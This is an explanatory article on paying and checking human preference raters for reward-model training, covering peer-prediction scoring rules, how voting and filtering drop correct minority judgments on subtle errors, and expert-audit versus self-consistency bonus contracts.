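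The prediction takes extra work on every item. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) argues that organizations are more likely to adopt rules that require only the answer. However, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a result by Jurca and Faltings that no such rule can guarantee strict honesty without some assumption about what people believe.

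### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh wanted a rule that would make people put in effort as well as report honestly. Earlier models treated a person's accuracy as given, whereas a rater can choose how carefully to read. Their solution resembles the correction in Cohen's kappa. For each task, a rater's payment is

$$R = A - B, \qquad B = f_1 f_2 + (1 - f_1)(1 - f_2)$$

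Here *A* is 1 if the rater and a peer agree and 0 if they don't, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the shares of other, separate tasks on which each gave a particular label. If both always choose the polished answer, *A* and *B* are both 1, so the raters earn nothing. Random guessing also earns nothing on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honesty form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more.

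The proof assumes that a rater who makes a full effort is right at least half the time. On pairs like the Munich one, raters are right 30 percent of the time, but with the rates above, the rule still rewards the rater who found the mistake, because agreement on the plainer answer is rare and therefore worth more. A rater who chooses the plainer answer matches the peer 30 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent on an unrelated pair, and so earns 17.5 cents on a $1 stake. A rater who stays silent matches 70 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent on an unrelated pair, and so loses 17.5 cents.

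That result depends on how the vendor records the labels. The calculation uses the labels "polished" and "plainer", but a vendor may show the two answers in random order and record only whether the rater chose the first or the second. Each label then comes up half the time, so the chance of agreeing on an unrelated pair is always 50 percent. A rater now loses 20 cents by reporting the mistake and earns 20 cents by staying silent, so the rule has the same effect as plain agreement scoring.

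The reward for effort is also small, though larger than under the prediction rule. With labels recorded as "polished" and "plainer", careful raters average 4.4 cents on a $1 stake, and a rater who never checks averages zero. The stake would have to be $48 for the average reward to cover $2.10 of checking. Dasgupta and Ghosh allow for this by scaling up the payments until they exceed the cost of effort.

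When impressions are a matter of degree, Frongillo and colleagues find this rule more robust than output agreement, because blind agreement is often unstable. But in many cases only one dividing line between the two labels is stable, and it depends on how raters' impressions are distributed, not on the vendor's instructions. Paying for agreement may therefore not get raters to treat every wrong date as decisive, even if the vendor wants them to. To give the vendor more control, Frongillo and colleagues suggest collecting finer labels, such as low, medium and high, and converting them to two categories afterward.

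### Agreeing on something cheaper

Raters can agree without guessing or reading carefully if they all notice the same superficial feature. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, make this objection with the example of students who grade one another's essays. A student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. Because all the students see these features, they can agree by basing their grades on them, even though the features may have little to do with the essay's quality.

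If everyone on a labeling project chooses the longer answer and the vendor records the labels as "first" and "second", Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays 1 − 0.5, or 50 cents on a $1 stake. Two honest raters who are each right 80 percent of the time agree on 68 percent of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), so they earn 18 cents, just over a third as much. They also have to put effort into reading the answers.

If the vendor records the labels as "longer" and "shorter" instead, always choosing the longer answer earns nothing. Raters could still all choose whichever answer has bullet points or a friendlier opening, so the vendor would have to anticipate every such cue.

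Gao and colleagues prove that, for any peer-prediction rule of the type they study, there is some situation in which honest, careful reporting isn't the best equilibrium for everyone. If careful judgment takes effort and an easy cue takes none, there is also a situation in which everyone would be better off using the cue. Payments depend only on the reports, so if the cue follows the same statistical pattern across raters as careful judgment, reporting it earns the same money and saves the effort.

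The results cover *universal* rules, which work for any group of three or more without knowledge of how people's impressions are distributed. These include output agreement and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but not Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method, which requires that knowledge, or Prelec's original method, which requires an unlimited number of people. The results also show only that bad situations exist. Preference labeling looks like a strong candidate, since length and polish are visible in every pair and Scale AI's raters have already used length to pass gold questions. Raters wouldn't need to conspire, because someone who expects others to skim can do well by skimming too. Experiments on whether people do this have had mixed results, according to Gao and colleagues.

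Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof avoids the problem by assuming that a rater who makes no effort is no better than a coin flip, and Liu and colleagues' model of preference labeling treats careless raters the same way. Two people flipping coins agree only half the time, so carelessness lowers agreement. But if careless raters choose the more polished answer, they agree with one another almost perfectly, and a vendor could mistake them for its best workers.

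Gao and colleagues propose having a trusted evaluator check a random sample of the reports and paying everyone a fixed amount for the rest. They prove that, under conditions met by the existing universal rules they know of, this takes no more checking than combining spot checks with peer prediction. When pay depends on peers, the checks must be frequent enough to draw a person away from what everyone else is doing, a problem that fixed payment avoids because it doesn't depend on what others do. But the evaluator must be good at finding mistakes, since one who misses 70 percent of them would penalize the same raters as the reviewer did.

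### Rules designed for comparisons

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule uses labels on other tasks to estimate how much agreement to expect by chance, so it assumes the tasks are alike. Comparisons don't fit this assumption well because they are related. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably also prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, used this relationship to design a payment rule in which each rater makes a single comparison.

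A rater compares the plainer Berlin answer (B) with the polished Munich answer (M). One peer compares a third answer, C, which is also plain and correct, with M, and another peer compares C with B. The rater earns a bonus for choosing the same position as the peer who judged C against M, and pays an equal penalty for choosing the same position as the peer who judged C against B. Saying "B beats M" therefore earns the bonus if C beats M and incurs the penalty if C beats B. A rater who prefers B to M, and knows nothing else, should expect M to be the weaker answer, so C should beat M more often than it beats B. The rater can therefore expect to earn more by answering honestly. If everyone always chooses the first answer, the bonus and the penalty cancel out.

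Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more. They assume strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, an even larger majority prefers A to C. They also assume that the answers seem equally good before anyone compares them, that raters are similar, and that each rater's comparison is an independent draw from the same distribution. Their model leaves out the effort of judging.

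A rater who has found a mistake in M that others miss knows more than the model allows. If only the 30 percent who catch the mistake prefer C to M, and people are evenly split between C and B, then with a $1 bonus, reporting "B beats M" loses 20 cents on average (0.3 − 0.5). Keeping quiet about the mistake and reporting "M beats B" earns 20 cents. The model fails here because the rater knows M looks better to other people than it is. The raters' preferences are still transitive, with M on top for most people.

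Chen and colleagues recognize a similar problem when people's tastes are polarized. In their example, an early adopter of new phones whose pay depends on two late adopters' answers may gain by misreporting. They consider their assumptions reasonable for judging the quality of language models' outputs because, they argue, people largely agree about it. But when mistakes are subtle, people may agree only because nearly all of them missed the same thing.

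Three of the same researchers and a new coauthor later returned to plain agreement in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Raters rank several items, gaining a point for each pair that a peer ranks in the same order and losing one for each pair the peer ranks in the opposite order. With only two items, this is output agreement. The researchers prove that honesty gives raters the best chance of reaching any given score, as well as the highest average score, so the rule should also work for raters worried about a cut-off. The rule also allows for differences in raters' accuracy.

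The main condition is that each rater's impressions are more likely to put two items in the right order than the wrong one, whatever the rater thinks of the other items. This condition fails when 70 percent of raters prefer the Munich answer, because their impressions are then more likely to be wrong. The condition would hold again if the "right order" were defined by how good the answers look to a typical rater. But then the rater who looked up the city would be counted as wrong, and a developer who pays for agreement would get an accurate record of what looks good.

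Chen and colleagues also show why some condition like this is necessary. If it fails, they can construct a case in which no fixed scoring rule based only on peers' reports makes honesty an equilibrium, provided the rule treats all items alike and favors agreeing with a perfectly informed peer. In their case, the peer knows the truth and the rater's own impression is usually wrong, so the rater does better to report the opposite of that impression. The careful rater is right and the peers are usually wrong, but the incentive is the same, because a rater who expects the peer to give the opposite answer gains by giving it too.

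Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater to stop raters from coordinating on a rule such as "always choose the first answer". Shuffling prevents coordination on position, but raters could still coordinate on choosing the longer answer. Rephrasing could even out differences in length and polish, but it would change what the developer wants people to judge, and an AI model doing the rephrasing could add or remove mistakes.

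Both papers test their rules on a dataset of people's sushi rankings. The 2024 test focused on 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than five minutes on their rankings. Most grew up in the same part of Japan, and the group was chosen so that their tastes would fit the model's assumptions. More than 75 percent would have received a positive payment for their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The 2026 test also tried reversed rankings, partly shuffled rankings and a fixed ranking unrelated to the person's tastes, and real preferences generally paid best. These results suggest that the rules can penalize random or arbitrary answers. A rater who keeps quiet about a mistake is instead giving the answer that most other people are likely to give.

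## Are correct minority judgments lost in practice?

In several experiments, people answered more accurately when they were paid for agreeing with someone else. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) describes three. Shaw, Horton and Chen tested many incentives on online workers who classified a website's content, and those based on agreement worked best. They concluded that workers who think about how others would answer judge more objectively. Huang and Fu asked people to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words and paid a bonus if the count matched that of one randomly chosen worker. This improved accuracy more than checking the counts against known answers did. Harris, whose résumé study came up earlier, paid workers for matching a human resources expert's ratings or penalized them for not matching, and the bonuses worked better.

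These results are consistent with the theory, because a rater gains by keeping quiet about a mistake only if they expect the other person to miss it. For someone who counts 12 nouns, 12 is also the best guess at what a peer will say, even if half of all workers miscount, because their mistakes go in different directions. Faltings and colleagues point out that Shaw's and Huang's experiments both used tasks of this kind, in which no answer was much more likely than the others. In the Munich pair, by contrast, seven in ten raters make the same mistake. Harris's workers did have a reviewer, but that reviewer was an expert, who is less likely than an ordinary reviewer to overlook what a careful worker has found.

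### A hint that misled many workers at once

Faltings and colleagues designed an experiment to make many people err in the same direction. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk a photograph of a crowd and asked them to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones. The right answer was 34. Some workers first read that such pictures contained 60 devices on average, some read that the average was 34, and some read neither figure. Each version of the task ran in two batches of 50, and the researchers discarded answers from anyone who had already worked on the same picture.

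The table shows how far the average answer was from 34.

| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents, no bonus | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 cent, no bonus | 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 cents for matching another worker | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 cent, plus a larger bonus for matching on an unexpected answer | not tested | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Simplified Bayesian truth serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

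When workers were paid a flat 5 cents, the misleading hint increased their error from 1.1 to 5.6 devices. Their answers shifted toward 60 without clustering there, so they weren't simply copying the hint. With a bonus for matching another worker, the error was 3.3, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

The researchers added the flat 1-cent payment to check whether the higher advertised price had attracted different workers. The results make the matching bonus look less useful. With the misleading hint, workers paid a flat 1 cent were off by 2.8, slightly less than those who could earn the bonus. They also did slightly better than the bonus group when there was no hint. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that paying for agreement corrects a shared mistake. It also doesn't show that such pay makes the mistake much worse, which is what a strong reading of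 the theory would predict.

One bonus, the *peer truth serum*, did help. It pays more for matching an unexpected answer than for matching a common one. Workers earned 6 cents for matching someone on a count away from the current average and 1 cent for matching close to it. The error fell to 0.8, which was significantly lower than with the flat 5 cents (p = 0.009) and lower, though not quite significantly, than with the ordinary matching bonus (p = 0.06). However, the offer may also have warned workers about the hint, because reading that unusual answers pay six times as much gives them a reason to distrust it and count again.

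In its full form, the peer truth serum divides a fixed amount by the share of answers on other tasks that matched the worker's. At the earlier rates, careful raters choose the plainer answer in one pair out of eight. If the fixed amount is 10 cents, a rater who reports the wrong-city error can expect 24 cents (0.3 × 10 ÷ 0.125), and one who stays silent can expect 8 cents (0.7 × 10 ÷ 0.875). But if the vendor records the labels only as "first" and "second", the incentive reverses, as it does under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and reporting the error pays 6 cents while staying silent pays 14. Faltings and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the payments needs to know about the likely bias.

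The Bayesian truth serum, in which workers also predict other people's answers, produced the largest errors. Many workers seem to have found it confusing. The share who called the task difficult rose from 9 percent to 28.5 percent, and the share who found the instructions clear fell from 95 percent to 78 percent. Vendors can't use such a rule to protect minority judgments unless raters understand it.

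None of these experiments tested whether people report an answer they know is right when they expect to be outvoted, which is the decision that matters most here. The workers who saw the misleading hint seem to have mostly believed their own counts. In another Mechanical Turk experiment, by Gao, Mao and others, workers learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, which is some evidence that people learn to match strategically. But those workers were playing a repeated game that took little effort, which Faltings and colleagues consider far removed from ordinary online work. A rater who labels pairs for the same project every day may be more like those players, especially if the vendor reports every mismatch.

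### What raters disagree about

Only some of the disagreement in preference data involves mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters, and HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA collection, has 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's. These figures leave out pairs for which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

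The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded why raters might have disagreed. Length was the most common reason, appearing in 38 percent of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. For example, one model took 356 words to say whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and another took 53. Formatting and literary taste also divided raters. About a fifth of the disputes arose from ambiguous prompts. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program), one model described itself as a server and the other displayed a command line and waited for input, and both responses were reasonable.

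Errors contributed to 14 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user asked for an algorithm to solve a number theory problem, and one answer offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. A rater who didn't know the mathematics could easily have accepted it.

Multiplying these figures by the share of pairs in dispute suggests that raters visibly split over an error in about 5.5 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 5.8 percent in HelpSteer2, or roughly one pair in eighteen. The estimate is loose because Zhang and colleagues developed their categories on 100 disputed pairs from each dataset, tested them on 50 more, and agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (kappa was just under 0.6). A disagreement can also have several causes, so raters may have split over length in a pair that happened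 to contain an error.

Zhang and colleagues mention that errors can be hard to detect, and that people who have detected the same error can disagree about how much it matters. A dispute over an error therefore doesn't show that some raters missed it. One rater may think that a wrong city ruins an answer about a football final, while another who also noticed it thinks that naming the right winner is enough. The majority has overlooked something only if it failed to detect the error. If every rater missed the wrong city, there would be no disagreement to study.

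### Disagreeing with oneself

Some disagreement comes from the way a project asks its question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people on a graduate computer science course judged 720 items from Anthropic's preference dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They judged each item in two formats at different times. In one, they compared the two responses directly. In the other, they rated each response separately from one to five, and the researchers inferred the preferred response from the ratings. Two people judged each item.

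When the two people compared responses directly, they gave the same verdict on 59 percent of the items, counting "no preference" as a verdict, and chose opposite responses on 19 percent. Each person's direct choices matched the verdicts from their own ratings only 60 percent of the time, and were the opposite 12 percent of the time. So people were barely more likely to repeat their own verdict in a new format than to share someone else's, though they contradicted themselves less often than they contradicted each other.

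Only about a quarter of the items that sharply divided people in one format also did so in the other, which suggests that few items stay ambiguous when the format changes. Comparing formats may also help a developer find overlooked errors, because a person who knows that the final was in Berlin should mark down the Munich answer in either format. Disputes that appear in both formats may therefore be more likely to involve a checkable fact, although Dsouza and Kovatchev did not test this.

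The students' instructions probably added to the disagreement, because they told people to judge "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined. Commercial instructions are usually more detailed, but they can still contain words that raters interpret differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A self-consistency check won't reveal this, because each rater may apply their own meaning consistently.

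Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that some labels don't express a preference. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer the same question differently a few months later. A rater can't easily skip a comparison because neither answer seems better. Time pressure also encourages snap judgments, which is a reason to expect more of these labels where pay rewards speed.

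When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a dataset, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Those raters were evidently doing more than adding noise that canceled out. But harmfulness has no answer key, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Some verdicts would probably have changed even if the researchers had removed the same number of raters at random.

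Researchers can't repeat this exercise on most datasets. *Consistency is Key* (2023) notes that researchers routinely report how well annotators agree with each other but rarely, if ever, how well they agree with themselves. Without repeated items, a rater who dissents because they found a mistake looks the same as one who chooses differently each time.

### When voting and filtering help

A developer with conflicting labels can take the majority's choice, drop the pair, or keep all the labels. The best option depends on why the raters disagreed.

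When labelers disagree about taste, the majority label hides that many people would prefer the other answer, though it isn't false. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups. The damage is small if the dispute is about necklace advice, but larger if the labels consistently go against the preferences of one group of users. Dropping the pair avoids taking sides, but then the model learns nothing about a choice it will have to make again.

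When raters disagree because the instructions are unclear, the remedy is to clarify the instructions. If three raters take "helpful" to mean informative and two take it to mean supportive, a majority vote selects the more common reading, which may not be the one the developer intended. If the developer drops the pair instead, nobody may discover that the instructions were at fault. Such disagreements make unclear instructions easy to detect, provided that somebody reads the raters' written reasons.

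Voting works well against carelessness when careless raters make independent mistakes. A rater who clicks at random will sometimes choose the worse answer, but two attentive raters will outvote that label. Voting works badly when careless raters share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer.

Errors that only some raters notice are the hardest case, because the minority may be the only raters who judged the pair correctly. NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 had about 10,000 pairs, after the company removed roughly 2,000 with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues restored the removed pairs to study them. If errors were as common among those pairs as in HelpSteer2's disputes generally, several hundred of them involved an error.

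Removing disputed pairs also makes a dataset look better than it is. Dsouza and Kovatchev placed each direct comparison on a five-step scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and removed the 13 percent of items on which the two people were at least three steps apart. Weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. But kappa was bound to rise, since they had removed the items with the most disagreement.

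This kind of rule can discard a pair because the rater who caught a mistake was confident about it. Suppose one rater finds the Munich answer slightly better, and a second rater, who has looked up the city, prefers the Berlin answer. If the second rater calls it slightly better, their ratings are two steps apart and the pair is kept. But if the second rater is confident enough to call it much better, the ratings are three steps apart and the pair is discarded.

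None of these studies counted how often the minority was right. Dsouza and Kovatchev had two people per item, so there was no minority. Zhang and colleagues recorded that an error was present, but not which side had chosen the answer containing it. They have released the individual labels, so someone could take the pairs on which MultiPref's raters split three to one, check the facts in both answers, and count how often the lone rater was right. This would take several minutes per pair.

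### Independent slips and shared mistakes

The distinction between independent and shared mistakes matters even more once the labels are used to train a reward model. In a hypothetical example, three raters independently judge every pair in two sets, and each pair has one clearly better answer. In the first set, each rater has a 20 percent chance of choosing the wrong answer through inattention. In the second, the better-written answer contains a subtle error that each rater has a 30 percent chance of catching, and raters who miss it choose that answer. The table shows how many of the labels in the training data would be correct.

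| What the developer trains on | Inattentive slips | Subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three labels | 80% | 30% |
| The majority label | 90% | 22% |
| Only pairs on which all three agree | 98% | 7% |

Voting and filtering both remove the inattentive slips, but they also remove most of the labels that were right about the subtle errors. With five raters instead of three, the majority label would be right 94 percent of the time in the first set and only 16 percent in the second, so paying for more raters widens the gap in accuracy between the two sets.

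Filtering puts fewer wrong labels into the training data than voting does, although a larger share of the labels it keeps are wrong. Out of 100 pairs with a subtle error, majority voting produces 78 wrong labels and 22 right ones. Requiring unanimity leaves 34 wrong and 3 right, so the developer has almost no correct labels to counteract the wrong ones.

If a reward model learned only from pairs like those in the second set, and could tell the answers apart only by how well written they were, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that training on every label would put the faulty answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.8 points. Training on majority labels would increase its lead to 1.3 points, and training on unanimous ones to 2.5. Inattentive slips are random, so they only narrow the better answer's lead. It stays ahead whichever method the developer uses, as long as raters are right more often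 than wrong.

In most of the pairs a real reward model learns from, the better-written answer may also be the more accurate one, so the labels teach the model to favor good writing, often with good reason. The model could learn from pairs like the Munich one that a wrong fact should outweigh good writing. But if most raters miss the wrong fact, these pairs teach the opposite, and collecting more labels from similar raters only reinforces that lesson. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* accordingly lists label noise separately from a bias toward long answers or confident wrong ones. It recommends fact-checking and expert labels to address the bias toward confident wrong answers.

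Raters can make the same mistake without copying one another. Faltings and colleagues describe workers who classify ten positive reviews in a row and then overlook that the eleventh is negative. They also describe people looking for grammatical errors who expect to find none because most sentences have none. If only one comparison in twenty contains a wrong city, raters will probably come to expect no errors too, and so miss more of them.

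### What the measurements cover

Zhang and colleagues tested whether including the minority's labels in training improves a reward model. They trained some models on the majority's choice alone and others on every rater's label, then measured how often each model predicted individual raters' choices on 500 pairs not used in training. On MultiPref, models trained on majority labels were right 66.3 percent of the time, and those trained on all labels 64.8 percent. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 68.3 and 67.8 percent. Removing scattered disagreement from the training data therefore improved this kind of accuracy only slightly. But accuracy here means matching what raters chose, so a model that favored the Berlin answer would score lower whenever most raters had chosen Munich.

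Training on every label made the models less confident in general, although in principle the minority's labels should lower confidence on disputed pairs in particular. On pairs where MultiPref's raters agreed, the average probability that the model gave to the answer it scored higher fell from 79 to 67 percent. With either kind of training, using similar scores for the two answers to identify disputed pairs worked slightly worse than guessing.

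Another of their models, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Someone who saw only the model's scores could easily mistake a strongly disputed pair for a fairly clear one.

An AI judge was no better at showing where people disagreed. On MultiPref it picked a winner in 74 percent of disputed pairs and 73 percent of those with clear agreement. A vendor that uses an AI model to review labels therefore can't assume that the model will decline to pick a winner in the pairs that most need a second look. Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. These models identified disputed pairs noticeably better than chance, and the best version did so without losing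 accuracy. However, their predictions don't show whether the raters disagreed about a fact or about the use of bullet points.

The clearest measurement of shared bias among these studies is still the count of devices in a crowd, where one misleading sentence increased the error of the group's average fivefold. That experiment shows how little a larger group helps when its members share a bias, but it did not involve a reward model. None of the studies compared a model trained on labels with independent mistakes to one trained on labels with shared mistakes, so none of them tests the calculation above.

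They also provide no direct evidence from a commercial pipeline in which agreement scores affect raters' pay. HelpSteer2 comes closest, because a company collected it and kept the individual labels. But a dataset contains only the labels raters chose to submit. If a rater noticed the wrong city but expected the others to miss it and voted with them to protect a score, that label would look like any other vote for Munich.

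## Can better checks and bonuses reward careful work?

A vendor can't tell from the labels alone who was careful, so it needs another way to measure care if it wants to reward it. Liu and colleagues work out how many labels a company would have to check and how it could then tie pay to the result.

In their model, a rater judges each pair carefully with probability η (eta) and otherwise flips a coin. A careful rater can still be wrong. If 80 percent of people would prefer the first answer after proper thought, a careful rater chooses it 80 percent of the time. The company can't observe η but can estimate it by having an expert label some of the same pairs or by showing the rater some pairs twice.

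### Comparing a rater with an expert

The chance that the rater and the expert agree is

$$\Pr(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + c\eta}{2}, \qquad c = \text{the average of } 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that a careful rater chooses the first answer and *p*ₑ the probability that the expert does. If both are always certain and always make the same choice, *c* is 1. If every pair is a toss-up for either of them, *c* is zero, and agreement is 50 percent however careful the rater is.

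Suppose *c* is 0.4, as it would be if about 82 percent of careful raters and 82 percent of experts favored the same answer in every pair. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 70 percent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 percent of pairs agrees 66 percent of the time. The vendor wants at most a 5 percent chance of passing the second rater and at least an 80 percent chance of passing the first. The number of labels the expert has to check is roughly

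$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.66 \times 0.34} + 0.842\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30}}{0.70 - 0.66}\right)^2 \approx 850$$

1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5 and 80 percent. At a hypothetical $6 per expert judgment, this audit costs $5,100, while a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week at $1.50 each earns $1,500.

Liu and colleagues arrive at a lower range, estimating that an expert needs to check 100 to 500 labels for three preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. A fourth dataset, Skywork, needs far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. The range is a minimum because it comes from a formula for the lowest error that any test could achieve, even with exact knowledge of how people in general would split on every pair. A real test may need more labels.

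The two calculations also count errors differently. The 850 comes from separate limits of 5 percent on passing the less careful rater and 20 percent on failing the careful one. Liu and colleagues add the two error rates and look for the point where the sum reaches what they call a reasonable level, which they don't quantify. With a total error of 25 percent, their formula gives a minimum of about 190 labels for the 70 and 66 percent example. A vendor that only counts agreements would need several times as many.

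They consider even a few hundred checks per rater per week too many, because a company that could afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labeling instead. It would then need a way to assess the experts.

Agreement with an expert also makes a poor cut-off when the two responses in a pair are close in quality. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI used a soft cut-off of 75 percent agreement with its researchers when it chose raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. A fully careful rater who averages 70 percent agreement would reach 75 percent on a 100-item test only about one time in six. OpenAI's items may have been clearer than those in the example, which would make the cut-off fairer.

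### Showing the rater the same pair twice

Liu and colleagues prefer the self-consistency check. A rater who flips a coin both times gives the same label half the time, while a careful rater nearly always repeats the earlier choice. They allow for some wavering with a number δ (delta), the share of pairs on which even a careful rater's second label is a coin flip. The two labels then match with probability

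$$\Pr(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1 - \delta)}{2}$$

When δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater matches 95 percent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 percent of pairs matches 86 percent of the time. The gap is nine points instead of four, so about 70 repeated pairs are enough to meet the same error limits, and they cost $105 at $1.50 each.

The table gives approximate numbers for other raters, with the same *c* and δ. In each row, the vendor wants to distinguish that rater from a fully careful one.

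| Share of pairs the rater judges carefully | Agreement with expert | Labels for expert to check | Agreement with self | Pairs to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40 | 50% | 10 |
| 50% | 60% | 140 | 72.5% | 20 |
| 80% | 66% | 850 | 86% | 70 |
| 90% | 68% | 3,300 | 90.5% | 220 |

Either check can identify a rater who never reads anything. A vendor that wants to reward small improvements in care needs far more data, and only the self-consistency check keeps the cost reasonable.

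This advantage depends on δ, which Liu and colleagues assume rather than measure. They use 0.02 for most of their contract simulations and try values up to 0.20. One small study suggests δ can be much higher. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 pairs, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent for pairs where they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent for pairs where they had called one slightly better.

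If a fully careful rater can do no better than 68 percent, δ is 0.64 and the vendor needs about 1,075 repeated pairs, more than the 850 labels in the expert audit. Repeating only pairs on which the rater had a strong preference would reduce that to about 560. But these estimates rest on only ten people, who could switch to "about the same" on the repeat, which counted as a mismatch and has no equivalent in Liu and colleagues' model. They may not have been fully careful, and many of the questions were personal, so their opinions may have been less settled than opinions about a football result.

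The vendor also has to choose when to repeat a pair. If the pair reappears within the hour, the rater may remember the earlier label and repeat it without rereading. After a few days, a careful rater is more likely to have changed their mind. A vendor could estimate δ by giving repeated pairs to a few trusted raters paid by the hour before using the check on anyone else.

### Turning the score into a bonus

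The company can base a rater's pay on the score in two simple ways. Under a *binary contract*, the rater gets a base payment plus a fixed bonus if the score reaches a threshold. Under a *linear contract*, pay rises steadily with the share of checks the rater passes.

For the 70 repeated pairs, a binary contract might pay $50 to any rater who matches on at least 65. A fully careful rater would earn the bonus 86 percent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 percent of pairs would earn it 6 percent of the time, so full care is worth an extra $40 on average. A linear contract at $1 per match would pay the two raters an average of $66.50 and $60.20, a difference of $6.30. To make full care worth the same $40, the company would have to pay about $6.35 per match and lower the base payment to keep total pay the same.

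Under both contracts, a rater's pay depends partly on luck. A fully careful rater misses the $50 bonus one time in seven, and most people want higher average pay in return for that risk. Liu and colleagues compare what the company gets under each contract with what it would get if it could see the rater's care directly and pay for exactly the right amount of care. The gap shrinks as the company checks more labels. If raters cared only about their average pay, the right linear contract would eliminate the gap, however few labels the company checked.

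With *n* checks, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under the best linear contract and 1/√(*n* log *n*) under the best binary one. If the company increases its checks from 100 to 400, the gap falls to a quarter of its earlier size under the linear contract but only to about 44 percent under the binary one, which would need about 1,060 checks to reach a quarter. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can shrink the gap faster than 1/*n*. These rates describe what happens as the number of checks grows large, so they don't show which contract is better for a company that checks 70 labels.

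The binary contract does worse because raters can respond to the threshold. Suppose the company repeats 1,000 pairs and pays the bonus for 90 percent agreement. A fully careful rater, who averages 95 percent, is almost certain to pass. But a rater who is careful on only 93 percent of pairs averages 92 percent and still passes about 99 times in 100, so has little reason to try harder. More checking makes the threshold more precise, which lets raters settle closer to it. The company can raise the threshold, but then careful raters fail more often. Frick, Iijima and Ishii found in earlier work that binary contracts do very well if a rater can choose only from a few fixed levels of effort, because the company can put the threshold between two of them. Raters can be slightly more or less careful, so the continuous version seems more realistic.

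A better check makes either contract cheaper. For a rater who is careful on 80 percent of pairs, with the values of *c* and δ used above, one repeated pair gives about nine times as much statistical information about care as one expert audit, so a linear contract can do equally well with about a ninth as many checks if it uses repeated pairs instead of audits. Liu and colleagues support all these claims with proofs and with simulations that use assumed formulas for effort and pay. They did not offer the contracts to real raters.

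### The rater who always picks the polished answer

The coin-flipping assumption leaves out careless raters who always choose the better-written answer, but Liu and colleagues' formulas can be extended to cover them. Such a rater gives the same label both times and so scores 100 percent on a self-consistency check, compared with 95 percent for a fully careful rater. At $1 per match on 70 repeated pairs, the careless rater earns $70, which is $3.50 more than the careful one. The careless rater also always earns the $50 bonus.

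Pairs that contain a subtle error widen the difference. If a rater has the same chance *q* of catching the error each time, the two labels match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². They always match for a rater who never catches the error, but match only 58 percent of the time for one with a 30 percent chance of catching it and 68 percent for one with an 80 percent chance. A rater who starts checking facts will look less reliable until the checking becomes almost perfect. The penalty may be smaller in practice, because a rater who has looked up the city once will probably remember it.

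Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tests alongside simple repetition, such as rewording an item or presenting it in a different order. Swapping the two answers would expose a rater who always clicks on the left, but not one who always picks the more polished answer. To catch the second kind of rater, a vendor could rewrite the correct answer in better prose and show the pair again. A rater who chose the correct answer only after the rewrite was probably judging the prose.

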